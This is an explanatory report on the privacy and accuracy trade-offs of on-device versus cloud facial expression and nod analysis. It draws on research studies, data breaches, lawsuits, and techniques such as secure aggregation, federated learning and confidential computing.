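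*Expression accuracy*, the share of test clips for which a model chooses the right expression, fell from 87.20% before the treatment to 78.84% after it. *Identity leakage*, the share of clips for which the face recogniser names the right actor, fell from 100% to 2.01%, or 45 of 2,232 clips. Guessing would get about 25 right. Ordinary blurring strong enough to bring leakage down to about 2% reduced expression accuracy to 21%, not much better than guessing among six expressions.

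Accuracy for sadness fell more than the average, from 80.8% to 40.9%, which would be a serious problem for a tool meant to notice distress.

The 2.01% figure comes from video that Xu and colleagues had altered to hide identity, so it cannot be generalised to other expression data, such as the untreated landmarks or blendshapes from an ordinary tool. Their recogniser used one random frame per clip, so it could not detect a characteristic way of moving. The system had also been trained to defeat this recogniser, and a different one might have identified more actors. When the researchers simulated an attacker who tried to reconstruct the original faces, leakage rose to 5.65%.

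### Can movement reveal a health condition?

Someone can learn sensitive things about a person from their movement without knowing their name. Miller and colleagues cite research linking body movement in virtual reality to autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and dementia. In most of that work, researchers measured a behaviour already known to indicate the condition. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (2023) describes a broader study, in which researchers surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, habits and health, and could infer over 40 personal attributes from their head and hand movements.

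FacePsy is closer to a video analysis tool because it uses a camera, facial movement and head pose. The app runs in the background on an Android phone. When the user unlocks the phone or opens one of 35 selected apps, the front camera takes about 2.5 pictures per second for ten seconds. The phone calculates 151 numbers from each picture, covering 12 action units, a smile, the openness of each eye, three head angles and facial landmarks. It then sends the numbers to a research server and deletes the pictures, so the processing is hybrid.

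Islam and Bae recruited 38 people, 25 of whom completed the four-week study and provided 544 usable days of data. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27, at the start, middle and end of the study. The researchers labelled a two-week period as a depressive episode if the participant scored at least 5 at both its start and its end. A score of 5 indicates mild symptoms, so the label is not a diagnosis. They labelled 14 periods as depressive and 30 as not depressive.

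They then tested a *universal* model, trained only on other participants' data, and a *hybrid* model, also trained on the same participant's data from other days.

| Measure | Universal model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, best set of features | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 51% | 69% |
| Share of depressive cases found | 96% | 62% |
| Share of warnings that were correct | 40% | 57% |
| AUC, head angles only | 0.27 | 0.75 |

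These results are weaker than the AUC of 0.81 suggests. About two-thirds of the periods were not depressive, so a model that always predicted "no episode" would have been about as accurate as the hybrid model. The universal model detected nearly all the depressive cases largely because it predicted episodes so often.

The difference between the models may have more to do with identity than with depression. Each label covers two weeks, so a model that recognises a participant can repeat the label from that participant's other days without detecting any symptoms. Islam and Bae acknowledge that their model might be picking up personal characteristics instead of the risk of depression. The head angles fit this explanation well, since predictions from them were worse than guessing for a new person and fairly good for a familiar one. If the explanation is right, FacePsy is evidence against its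 developers' claim that such measurements do not reveal identity.

Even the universal model's 0.67 may be too high. It was the best result from nine sets of features, and the model scored only 0.40 when it used all the features. The researchers chose the 27 features behind the best result by their correlation with depression across the dataset, which apparently included the people later used for testing. Several of the strongest features were totals for a whole morning, such as the sum of all the eye-openness readings. A total grows with the number of pictures, so these features may partly reflect how often someone picked up their phone. The participants were also few and not typical of the population. Of the 19 who gave their ethnicity, 15 were Asian, and 18 of the 19 who gave their education had a degree.

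Islam and Bae report similarly modest results from a larger project, MoodCapture, which followed 177 people for 90 days using phone pictures. Its balanced accuracy was 61% for people new to the model, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too low to responsibly diagnose a stranger. A more realistic concern is that an employer with months of recordings of the same person could look for changes from that person's usual behaviour.

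### Which derived data can identify someone?

One FacePsy participant was only a little reassured that the app deleted the pictures, noting that companies no longer need the original image once they have extracted data from it. How well deletion protects users depends on what the software keeps. The table ranks common kinds of derived data, assuming no name is attached. The last three rows are based on reasoning because none of these experiments tested them. The table does not address whether the law counts any of the data as biometric.

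| What the software keeps | Can it identify a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks for every frame | Yes, often | They record the shape of the face as well as its movement |
| Blendshapes or similar expression values for every frame | Yes, within a known group | They identified speakers in about half of clips across calls |
| Action units for every frame | Probably, but less easily than landmarks | They lose some small movements |
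| Head angles for every frame | Sometimes | They identified about one person in five among 511, on a single day |
| Times of individual nods or expression labels | Yes, if a recording exists | Anyone can check who nodded at that moment |
| One person's total for a meeting | Rarely | Many people have similar totals |
| Total for a large group | Hardly ever | It contains no individual's pattern |

A group average can still reveal an individual's score if it changes when someone joins or leaves. Suppose ten listeners have an average engagement score of 70, and the average falls to 67 when an eleventh arrives. If the other scores have not changed, the newcomer's score is 11 × 67 − 10 × 70 = 37. The host can work this out from the dashboard and the list of participants, even if the tool never stores individual scores.

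## What does local processing protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Local processing mainly protects people from whoever runs the servers, and much less from whoever sees the results. Suppose Ruth is at home testing a shopping website for a usability researcher. Her webcam films her for one minute as she nods twice and frowns at the checkout page.

### One minute of video

A cloud tool encrypts the video in Ruth's browser and uploads it to a server. Her internet provider can see which server she contacted, when, and roughly how much she sent, but not her face. The server then decrypts the video, because an ordinary model can't analyse encrypted video. From then on, Ruth's privacy depends on the cloud provider's rules and on whether its staff follow them, although some specialised hardware can hide the picture even from staff.

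AWS's face analysis service is one example. According to the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, AWS may store customers' pictures and video, and may use them to develop its AI unless the customer opts out. Authorised employees have access, and customers can ask for deletion. If the researcher rents the tool from a small company that uses AWS, that company is the customer, so only it can opt out or request deletion, and Ruth may not know about the arrangement.

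A local tool downloads the model and runs it on Ruth's laptop. Each frame stays in memory only until the software has measured it. The strictest kind of local tool shows Ruth the two nods and the frown it detected, then deletes those results when she closes the page.

Some information may still go to the company that made the model. In its *MediaPipe APIs Terms of Service*, last modified in April 2026, Google promises that its MediaPipe toolkit processes pictures and video entirely on the device. The toolkit does send Google usage data, such as which app ran the model, how many times, and on what type of media. Google could learn from this that the app had analysed some video, but not that someone in it had frowned.

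The table assumes that the cloud tool stores the video and that the local tool neither stores nor sends anything except usage data.

| Who | Cloud tool | Local tool |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | Time, destination and size of the upload | Download of the model, and some usage traffic |
| Provider's staff | Video and results, if they have access | Usage data |
| Subcontractors | Video, if the provider sends it out for review or labelling | No video |
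| Intruder on the provider's servers | All video and results in storage | Usage data, and perhaps a way to tamper with updates |
| Court with an order | Stored video and results, from the provider | Whatever remains on Ruth's laptop |
| Provider's training pipeline | Video, unless the terms or an opt-out prevent it | No video |
| Host | Results, and often the video too | Nothing, unless Ruth shares the results |
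| Other software on the device | The camera and screen, if it has access | The same |

The last row doesn't change because a malicious program with access to Ruth's webcam can watch her whichever tool she uses.

### How much data leaves the device?

An uncompressed colour frame of 1280 by 720 pixels takes up 2,764,800 bytes at three bytes per pixel. The measurements take up much less space. At four bytes per number, 478 three-dimensional landmarks need 5,736 bytes, 52 blendshapes need 208, and three head angles need 12. The table gives the totals at 30 frames a second.

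| Data | Bytes per frame | Per second | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed picture | 2,764,800 | 82.9 MB | 4.98 GB |
| Landmarks | 5,736 | 172 kB | 10.3 MB |
| Blendshapes | 208 | 6.24 kB | 374 kB |
| Head angles | 12 | 360 bytes | 21.6 kB |

The uncompressed picture is 482 times as large as the landmarks and 230,400 times as large as the head angles, but software normally compresses video before sending it. At an assumed two million bits per second, Ruth's minute of video would take up about 15 MB, about one and a half times as much as the uncompressed landmarks. Sending landmarks instead may therefore save little bandwidth, although it leaves out the picture.

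Leaving out the picture does reduce exposure. Three head angles can't show Ruth's living room, the letter on her desk or the child who walks in behind her. They also limit what anyone can do with the data later, whereas a company that has kept the video can run next year's model on it to measure things nobody had thought of measuring, such as Ruth's heart rate from the colour of her skin.

A small file can still identify someone. A phone number, for example, takes about ten bytes. The 16 bits needed to tell the Beat Saber players apart take two bytes, and the head angles from a single frame take 12. Most of those 12 bytes describe where the head is pointing and reveal little about whose head it is, but the data accumulates across frames. A year of weekly one-hour meetings produces about 67 MB of head angles per person, as much as four and a half minutes of the compressed video.

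The default output can also be the more revealing data. According to Google's *Face landmark detection guide for Web*, the model returns landmarks by default, while developers have to switch on blendshapes. A developer who saves the default output may therefore keep more identifying data than the tool needs.

### The case for local processing

The best argument for local processing is that it avoids creating a central store of faces. An intruder who breaks into one company's servers can take recordings of thousands of people at once. To get the same recordings from people's own laptops, the intruder would have to break into thousands of them, and would find no recordings if the tool had deleted each frame.

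A recent breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, illustrates the risk of a company holding people's video recordings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed the breach. A hacking group published samples that included two videos said to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, and claimed to have up to four terabytes of data. Bindley (2026) reports in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued* that at least seven class actions followed within weeks, alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews and facial biometric data. Mercor disputes the claims, and the extent of the breach remains uncertain.

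A central store can also hold a very large number of records. *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a dark-web service claimed to hold more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licence records. These are identity documents rather than face video, but a thief could not collect that many by stealing individual wallets.

A large provider with a security team may protect its servers much better than Ruth protects her laptop, so if the local tool kept recordings, a cloud copy could be safer for any one person than a copy on their own device. When the tool deletes each frame, Ruth has no old frames to protect.

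Local processing also makes it harder to reuse faces for a new purpose. In 2014, the founder of Clarifai, a facial recognition company, asked for data from OkCupid, a dating site whose founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, OkCupid gave the company access to nearly three million user photos, despite its privacy policy and with no contractual limits on their use. OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled in March 2026. If the photos had existed only on their owners' phones, Clarifai would have had to ask nearly everyone in them. A dating site couldn't necessarily work that way, since it has to show people's photos to strangers, but an expression tool usually doesn't need the picture once it has measured the face.

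Reuse can also expose footage to people the user never expected to see it. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) describes a lawsuit over Meta's smart glasses, which send pictures to Meta's servers when the wearer uses certain AI features. Workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, had told Swedish newspapers that they reviewed footage of people undressing or using the bathroom. Some reported seeing identifiable faces even though Meta was supposed to have anonymised the material. In August 2026, the plaintiffs extended the case to bystanders, who had never bought the glasses or accepted any terms. Meta denies the allegations and says it filters the data to protect privacy. No court has ruled on the allegations.

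People wear smart glasses in more intimate places than they use a meeting webcam, so this footage was probably more sensitive than anything an audience-reaction tool would collect. But a provider of such a tool that wants to improve its expression labels may also need people to look at faces and label them, and those people may work for another company in another country.

Users of a strict local tool don't have to trust a company's promise to delete their faces from its servers, which they usually can't verify. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified the deletion in April 2026, more than a decade after it received the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. In Bloomberg Law's *Kenvue to Pay $4.7 Million to Settle Neutrogena Face Scan Suit* (2026), plaintiffs who had scanned their faces with a phone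 or webcam to get a skin assessment alleged that the company behind the tool had obtained insufficient consent and published no data retention schedule.

These cases are good evidence that companies can lose, reuse or hold on to images of faces, but they don't show how often this happens. Several rest on allegations, and none concerns a tool that counts nods in meetings.

### The host may still get the score

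Many people worry more about the host than the provider. A job applicant may not care whether a data centre in another state briefly held her video, but care a great deal that an employer received a low rating for her personality.

HireVue, which runs online video interviews for employers, agreed to a $3.75 million settlement under an Illinois biometric privacy law. The settlement covers Illinois residents who completed interviews between January 2017 and June 2026 (Open Class Actions, *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement*, 2026). The original complaint alleged that an algorithm analysed applicants' facial geometry to rate qualities such as emotional intelligence, without the required disclosures and consent (ClassAction.org, *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants’ Facial Scans*).

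Suppose the same analysis had run on the applicants' own phones, which then deleted the video and sent only a rating. HireVue would not have held video of their faces. But the employer would have received the same rating, and the applicants would have had even less chance of challenging it, because nobody could have checked the video to see what the algorithm had analyzed.

Companies that advertise local processing sometimes overlook that the results may still be linked to a person. MorphCast, which sells emotion analysis that runs in the browser, promises that images of the user's face never leave the device. The company does handle what it calls "statistical, aggregated, and anonymous emotional data", and argues that nobody can link this data to a person. In support, it notes that the software doesn't detect when one person replaces another in front of the camera. That is good evidence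 that the software doesn't recognise faces, but a host with a list of participants may still be able to put names to the results.

### Whose device is it?

On-device processing offers less privacy when someone else controls the device. In many workplaces, the employer owns the laptop, chooses the software and can inspect the files. Even if a tool keeps its engagement score on that laptop, a separate monitoring program might take a screenshot that includes the score. According to Bindley, the workers suing Mercor allege that the company monitored their computers and shared the resulting data with clients.

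Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025) describes a case against Lytx, which supplied transport companies with AI cameras that allegedly scanned truck drivers' faces inside the cab. Even if such a camera did all its analysis on the device, someone other than the driver would control it.

The device may also belong to another private individual. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes an ear-mounted camera and microphone that sends recordings only to the wearer's phone, which analyses them without a cloud service. This keeps the wearer's data on the wearer's equipment, but anyone in front of the camera is analysed by a stranger's phone.

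Local software can collect more than a cloud service does. McDuff and colleagues' emotion-sensing platform could run in either place. In the cloud, it received video and sound. On the user's own computer, it could also record which applications were open, details of calendar events and how positive or negative the user's emails were. The platform also made its output available to other applications that had permission. The researchers obtained explicit consent for all this and did not store the text of emails. Still, an installed program can often reach data that a website with webcam access cannot, and people may be more willing to install it because it is "local".

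### What stays on the device, and what can change

Many local tools keep a record because users want to compare today's presentation with last month's. Tussa and colleagues' phone app stores transcripts, scene descriptions and embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise content). The team also plans a feature to select which captured moments are important enough to archive.

The app encrypts these records, which helps if a thief steals a locked phone. Encryption is less useful against someone who can unlock it, such as a partner who knows the passcode. That person could never have got into a provider's server, so a local log can increase the risk from people close to home while reducing the risk from strangers. Police or a court may also obtain the device. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* notes that recordings from Amazon's voice assistant have served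 as evidence in criminal trials. Investigators could be similarly interested in a log of someone's facial expressions. Deleting the log would keep it from them, while moving it from a server to a laptop only changes where they have to look.

A tool that is local today may also stop being local after an update. In Google's 2021 version of the MediaPipe terms, the passage on usage data covered only the Android toolkit. By April 2026, it covered all versions, including the one for web browsers. The change was modest, because Google kept its promise not to send pictures or video, but it shows that a provider can change what else the software sends while the analysis stays "on-device".

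Amazon went much further with its Echo speakers, withdrawing a setting that processed voice requests on the speaker without sending recordings to Amazon. According to Popular Science, Amazon emailed people who used the setting on March 14, 2025 to say that it would end two weeks later. Amazon's new generative AI features needed the computing power of its cloud. Users could still ask Amazon not to save their recordings, but this disabled the feature that recognised individual voices, and they again had to trust Amazon to delete the recordings. A provider of facial analysis could do the same if a better model turned out to be too large to run on a laptop.

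An attacker could also change what the software does. The breach at Mercor began with malicious code that hackers had planted in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers typically download millions of times a day, Nolan reports. Its maintainers removed the code within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A similar attack on a popular face-tracking library could turn it into spyware on every computer that loaded the new version. Google's web guide makes this risk easy to overlook because its example code has the browser fetch the latest version of some components from an outside server. Developers who copy the example will automatically get security fixes along with any other changes, including malicious ones. Local processing therefore removes the central store of faces as a target, but attackers can still target the channel that delivers updates.

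### The video call itself

Ruth was using a website alone, so a local tool could keep her picture on her laptop. In a video meeting, her picture usually passes through the call provider's servers, so local analysis keeps only the measurement of her face out of the cloud.

Encryption doesn't necessarily prevent the company from seeing the video. In an ordinary Zoom meeting, a Zoom server generates the encryption key and gives it to the participants (Zoom, 2020). Zoom acknowledges in *7.2 Enhanced Encryption* that someone with access to the memory of the relevant servers might be able to obtain the key and decrypt the meeting. If the host uses cloud recording, Zoom's servers decrypt the video and store the file. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix A*, Zoom says it doesn't store the key or have direct access to it, but the design would make it possible for Zoom, or for hackers or government agents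 who broke into its servers, to decrypt a meeting.

Adding a local nod counter to one of Ruth's ordinary calls gives Zoom no more information than it already had. A cloud nod counter would send video of her face to a second company, with its own staff, subcontractors and retention rules. Local analysis is still the better choice, but it prevents only this additional exposure.

She would gain more by combining it with *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the participants' devices have the key. Zoom's servers then pass on video that they cannot read. A cloud tool that relied on those servers could not analyse the faces, but a local tool still could, because it measures the picture before Ruth's computer encrypts it. FutureCIO's *Zoom Workplace now includes post-quantum end-to-end encryption* lists cloud recording, live transcription, polling and Zoom's AI assistant among the features that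 stop working when this encryption is on. According to Zoom's *7.3 End-to-End Encryption*, participants must also use Zoom's own app, so nobody can join by telephone or from a web browser.

The other participants still receive Ruth's video. Any of them can record their screen and upload the recording to a cloud service, whatever software she chose.

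## Can models on ordinary devices do the work, and what can be done when they cannot?

Phones and laptops can already track a moving head and classify posed expressions in real time. It is much less certain how well they read the faint expressions of people in ordinary meetings, because most researchers test their models on actors or on volunteers who follow instructions.

### Expressions on a phone

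*Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* (Aldenhoven, Nissen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs very little computing. The researchers asked 31 adults to pose seven emotions in front of an iPhone 14 Pro, which recorded 52 blendshapes per frame through Apple's ARKit software. Staff demonstrated each expression first.

The researchers averaged the recordings of each emotion to get a typical pattern, or *prototype*. To classify a new face, the software treats its blendshapes *v* and each prototype *p* as lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity:

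cos(*v*, *p*) = (*v* · *p*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, using made-up values for smiling, lowering the brow and opening the jaw, a faint smile of (0.4, 0, 0.1) scores 1 against a joy prototype of (0.8, 0, 0.2), though it is half as strong. It scores about 0.03 against an anger prototype of (0, 0.9, 0.1). The software picks the emotion with the highest score.

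The software was right 68.3% of the time, while three human raters who watched the videos averaged 58.9%. The best rater scored 64.75%, and guessing would give about 14%. The software recognised 97% of the joyful faces but only 47% of the contemptuous ones.

These figures probably flatter the software. The prototypes included the recordings used for testing, although each recording made up only about 3% of its prototype. The software also adjusted every blendshape to the participant's own average and range, so a new user would first have to pull a variety of faces. (The percentages for the software correspond to 32 recordings per emotion, one more than 31 participants would produce, so it may not have judged exactly the same clips as the raters.)

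The human scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's figure for agreement between the raters, which is 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three people who each pick the right emotion out of seven more than half the time should reach about 0.27, even if their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of the reported figures is therefore probably wrong, so the claim that the phone beats people rests on weak evidence.

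The app used between half and all of one processor core and about 250 MB of memory. The researchers did not report battery drain, and it is hard to predict from five-second recordings how the app would perform in an hour-long meeting. About a fifth of the data came in at 30 frames per second instead of 60, possibly because the phone slowed down to avoid overheating.

### Expressions of people the model has never seen

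*A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers combined two collections of acted emotional clips and trained six models on landmarks and blendshapes to choose among six labels. They tested each model only on actors it had not seen in training, and compared the results with those of ResNet50, a widely used image model.

| Input | Model | Accuracy |
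|---|---|---|
| Landmarks and blendshapes | Best of the six | 58.1% |
| Landmarks and blendshapes | Smallest of the six | 57.2% |
| Landmarks and blendshapes | Weakest of the six | 55.1% |
| Blendshapes only | Adapted from the smallest | 53.6% |
| Landmarks only | Adapted from the smallest | 48.6% |
| Pictures | ResNet50 | 52.0% |

The smallest model has 208,870 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. ResNet50 has 124 times as many. (The count for the smaller model leaves out the separate model that finds the landmarks.)

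Landmarks cannot contain more information than the pictures they come from, so ResNet50's lower score must have another explanation. The researchers had trained it on general photographs and then adjusted only its last layers, while the smaller models were trained entirely on faces. Accuracy also varied by about six points between groups of actors, roughly as much as the gap between ResNet50 and the best model. The test shows that a small model given only landmarks can compete with an ordinary image model. But even the best model mislabelled four clips in ten, although the actors were trying to display an emotion.

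The blendshape result is useful for privacy. Leaving out the landmarks, which record the shape of a face, lowered performance by only 3.5 percentage points. A developer who can accept that loss can discard the more identifying data.

### Expressions in a web browser

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, built an on-screen avatar that responds to the user's mood. Its expression model runs in the browser on about five webcam frames per second. The software crops each frame to the face if it can, shrinks it to 64 by 64 grey pixels and calculates a probability for each of eight labels. This analysis sends no video to a server, and because it runs in the browser, a website can use it without asking the user to install anything.

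However, the browser then passes the most probable label and the conversation so far to GPT-4o-mini, a language model in OpenAI's cloud. The system is therefore hybrid, and OpenAI learns that the user looked sad even though it never receives the face. The researchers tested the avatar on 36 young adults to compare ways of showing that it was listening. They did not measure how often the labels were right.

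### Nods and head shakes

Calculating head angles takes even less computing once the software has found the landmarks. *STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with at most 43,000 parameters. Together with Google's landmark model, it processed 111 frames per second without a graphics card, nearly four times the usual webcam rate.

A more accurate version with a different landmark model had an average error of 3.51 degrees on a dataset it was not trained on. The average nod in Kato and colleagues' recordings was not much larger, at about four degrees. But a nod detector measures changes in pitch, so a constant error cancels out. If every reading is three degrees too high, a head that drops from 0 to −4 degrees appears to drop from 3 to −1, which is still a change of four degrees. An error that varies from frame to frame would do more harm, and the published average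 does not separate the two kinds.

Frame rate can matter more than model size. *SpecTracle* (Xuan, Viswanath and colleagues, 2023) ran a face-tracking model for augmented-reality headsets on two generations of iPhone. The table shows how many frames several systems would capture during a half-second nod.

| System | Frames per second | Frames per nod |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark of six expression models | 2 | 1 |
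| Gedeus and colleagues' browser model | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Xuan and colleagues, iPhone 7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Xuan and colleagues, iPhone 11 | 24.4 | 12 |
| Common webcam rate | 30 | 15 |

A tool that analyzes five frames per second can catch a smile but will miss many nods. To detect both, a developer can track the head in every frame and run the slower expression model on every sixth.

*Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) describes Novecs, a tool that runs locally alongside a Zoom call. It looks for nods in one second of head-pitch data and deletes each frame after processing. Its developers reduced false alarms by accounting for general head movement.

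Eye tracking, which helps to tell nods from glances, can also run locally. In *Measuring Browser Webcam Gaze Honestly* (2026), a browser-based eye tracker typically took about 22 milliseconds per frame, within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. The test involved only one user, and the tracker could not reliably locate the gaze to within two degrees. It was accurate enough to tell whether the user was looking at the screen or the desk, but not which line of text they were reading.

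Recent accuracy figures for detecting nods in real meetings are hard to find. Langholz and Brasher cite an older system that reached 86%, but it used Microsoft's Kinect depth sensor instead of a webcam. Yaseen and Jamil (2025) write in *FaceGest* that existing test collections are mainly still images of emotions, which cannot show a nod. Their own collection includes nods and head shakes, and could make local detectors easier to compare.

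### Would a larger model do better?

None of these studies tested a large cloud model on the same clips, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by processing video locally.

The closest comparison is with OpenFace 3, a heavier research program that Aldenhoven and colleagues ran on a powerful workstation. It recognised disgust in 59.9% of frames but sadness in only 29.9%, and took a minute and a half to process a five-second video. The comparison was not fair, because the phone's prototypes came from these same recordings, while OpenFace was trained on other pictures and could also label a frame "neutral". The graphics card was only about 10% busy, so the delay may have come from how the program was set up.

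General vision-language models, which did well on still portraits in Hallmen and colleagues' test, are probably a better reason to use a server. Small ones can fit on a laptop or a recent phone. A model with two billion parameters, for example, takes up one gigabyte when each parameter is stored at four bits. But such a model has nearly 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one in the benchmark, and none of these experiments measured its speed or accuracy on a phone or laptop.

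### Smaller models can be less fair

Developers often compress a model to fit it on a phone. They may use *pruning*, which removes the connections that seem to matter least, or *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Even when compression lowers average accuracy only slightly, it can lower accuracy a lot for some people.

Suppose a model is right for 810 of 900 people in a majority group and 85 of 100 in a minority group. After pruning, it is still right for 810 people in the majority but for only 70 in the minority. Overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.5 points, from 89.5% to 88%, but the minority's accuracy has fallen by 15 points.

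In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) found that the difference in accuracy between men and women in models that recognise spoken commands could change with the degree of pruning, the choice of a lightweight design, the sample rate and the form of the input. They studied voices, so the size of the effect may not carry over to faces. But facial tools involve similar choices, such as shrinking the picture or analysing fewer frames.

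Differences between devices are another source of unfairness. In Xuan and colleagues' test, the older iPhone ran at little more than half the frame rate of the newer one. If a similar tool scored job applicants by their nods, it could miss more nods from those with cheap phones. A cloud service can run the same model for everyone, although it cannot fix a poor picture from an old camera.

Adapting a model to each user can help. Xuan and colleagues improved their tracking by 42.3% after users spent about 11 seconds making a set of expressions. But a developer still has to measure accuracy separately for each group, with enough people in each. Aldenhoven and colleagues' participants were nearly all white. Two were of Arab descent and one was of Asian descent, far too few to test for differences in accuracy.

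### Sending results or altered pictures

When a developer needs a server, the simplest alternative to uploading ordinary video is to send only derived data, as Gedeus and colleagues do with their expression labels. The server then cannot check a doubtful label against the video, and the person on camera still has to trust whoever receives the labels.

Another option is to alter the picture before it leaves the device, which preserves more detail for the server's model. This reduces accuracy, as Xu and colleagues found when they removed identity from video. *Variational Encoder—Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-Functional-Design (Group) Emotion Recognition* (Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué, 2026) cites researchers who masked the face completely and inferred emotion from the surroundings. That may work for a photo of a birthday party, but a webcam picture with the face masked contains little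 else from which to infer emotion.

They also cite *secure multi-party computation*, a method that classifies video while it stays encrypted. The device splits every number into random-looking shares for different servers. A pixel with a brightness of 120 might become 847 for one server and 273 for another. Adding the shares and dropping the thousands digit gives 120, but neither share reveals anything on its own. The servers can add such numbers separately but must exchange messages to multiply them. The method is slow because a video model multiplies millions of numbers per frame. The companies running the servers could also recover the video by combining their shares.

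### Reporting only on the group

A presenter often needs to know only how the audience as a whole is reacting. Augusma and colleagues designed a model that labels a whole scene as positive, neutral or negative and never outputs an emotion for an individual. It was right for up to 90.06% of pictures in a collection of social gatherings, and for 79.77% of clips in a video collection. The researchers chose its settings using the same data that produced these scores, so the scores may be slightly too high.

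The model still receives the full picture, and Augusma and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee of anonymity. The version that scored 90.06% also maps each person's body and face internally. A second version maps limbs and facial features across the whole scene without assigning them to individuals. It scored 89.92%, so most of the privacy gain inside the model came with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing these internal maps altogether when the model is in use lowered accuracy by about seven points, to 82.95%.

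In a video meeting, a group model would need everyone's picture in one place. It is safer for each device to measure its own user and send a disguised number. Suppose Ana nods three times, Ben five times and Cal once. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its count and the other subtracts:

- Ana's device sends 3 + 40 + 8 = 51.
- Ben's device sends 5 − 40 + 17 = −18.
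- Cal's device sends 1 − 17 − 8 = −24.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total of nine nods without anyone's count being revealed. This technique is called *secure aggregation*. Each participant's device has to be able to run the tool, and the system needs a plan for people who drop out, because their secret numbers would no longer cancel. Like any group total, the result does not protect individuals in very small groups.

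### Cameras that record only changes in brightness

An *event camera* does not take pictures. Each of its pixels reports separately when its brightness changes by more than a set proportion:

|log(new brightness) − log(old brightness)| ≥ *C*

If the threshold *C* is 0.2, a pixel that brightens from 100 to 125 sends a signal because the logarithm of its brightness rises by 0.22, but one that brightens from 100 to 110 does not. A motionless face therefore produces almost no data, while a nod produces a burst of signals along the edges of the head.

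Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-DVS*, filmed 15 people with an event camera and an ordinary camera at the same time. A face recogniser identified the person in 98.34% of the ordinary recordings but only 32.12% of the event recordings. The event-camera rate is still nearly five times the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 people, and a recogniser designed for event data might do better. Event cameras also capture movement precisely, and movement can identify people.

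The event camera's main advantage may be in very low light. Chen and colleagues asked 15 participants to perform 29 facial and head movements. In very low light, their model recognised 37.35% of the movements from event data and 8.93% from ordinary video. In brighter conditions, the event camera led by only about three percentage points. They tested the model on people it had not seen in training, but there were only three of them.

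The evidence on emotions is weaker still, because the researchers made their emotion clips by converting ordinary videos with a simulator. Laptops and phones do not usually have event cameras, so this option suits a car or a laboratory better than an online meeting.

### Learning from users without collecting their videos

*Federated learning* is meant for providers that want to improve their models using real faces without collecting the videos. Salman and Busso (2022) simulated such a system in *Privacy Preserving Personalization for Video Facial Expression Recognition Using Federated Learning*, treating each person in the test data as a separate user.

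The server first sends everyone the same model. Each device uses it to label its own user's videos and keeps only those where the model is more than 50% confident. It then retrains the last part of the model, treating these labels as correct. The device sends the new parameters to the server, which averages them across users and sends out the improved model. Salman and Busso's model has about 3.1 million parameters, but each device returns only 208,582, or about 830 kB at four bytes each.

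The table shows the results as F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Test collection | Original model | Shared model after averaging | Personal model on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, six expressions | 59.5% | 60.9% | 64.5% |
| MSP-IMPROV, four expressions | 52.6% | 56.0% | 58.6% |

The personal models did best, and a device can train one without sending anything. Sharing mainly benefits the provider and future users. (The paper's training, development and test groups for CREMA-D add up to 111 people, although the collection has only 91 actors, so some people may have been in more than one group.)

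Personal training does not help with every expression. On MSP-IMPROV, the score for anger fell from 18.3% to 12.1%, perhaps because a model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its mistakes.

Federated learning also carries a privacy risk because the device must keep videos of the user until training is finished, whereas a strict local tool deletes each frame at once. An attacker may also be able to work out something about the videos from the parameters a device sends, though Salman and Busso did not test this. Secure aggregation can hide each user's parameters from the server. Adding random noise can limit what the averaged parameters reveal, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

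### Servers that the operator cannot look into

*Confidential computing* lets a large model analyse ordinary video on a server while hiding the video from the company that runs the server. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google introduced Private AI Compute in 2025. Both run AI features that need more computing power than a phone has.

Before sending any data, the phone checks which software the server is running. A chip in the server signs a digital fingerprint of that software, a step called *attestation*. If the fingerprint matches an approved version, the phone encrypts the data with a key that only the protected part of the server can use. The server decrypts the data there, runs the model and returns the result. Apple publishes its server software in a public log so that outside researchers can inspect it, and its devices send data only to servers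 whose software is in the log.

This avoids the loss of accuracy from altering pictures or using small models. The drawbacks fall mainly on the provider, which needs special hardware and cannot look at users' data to investigate a fault.

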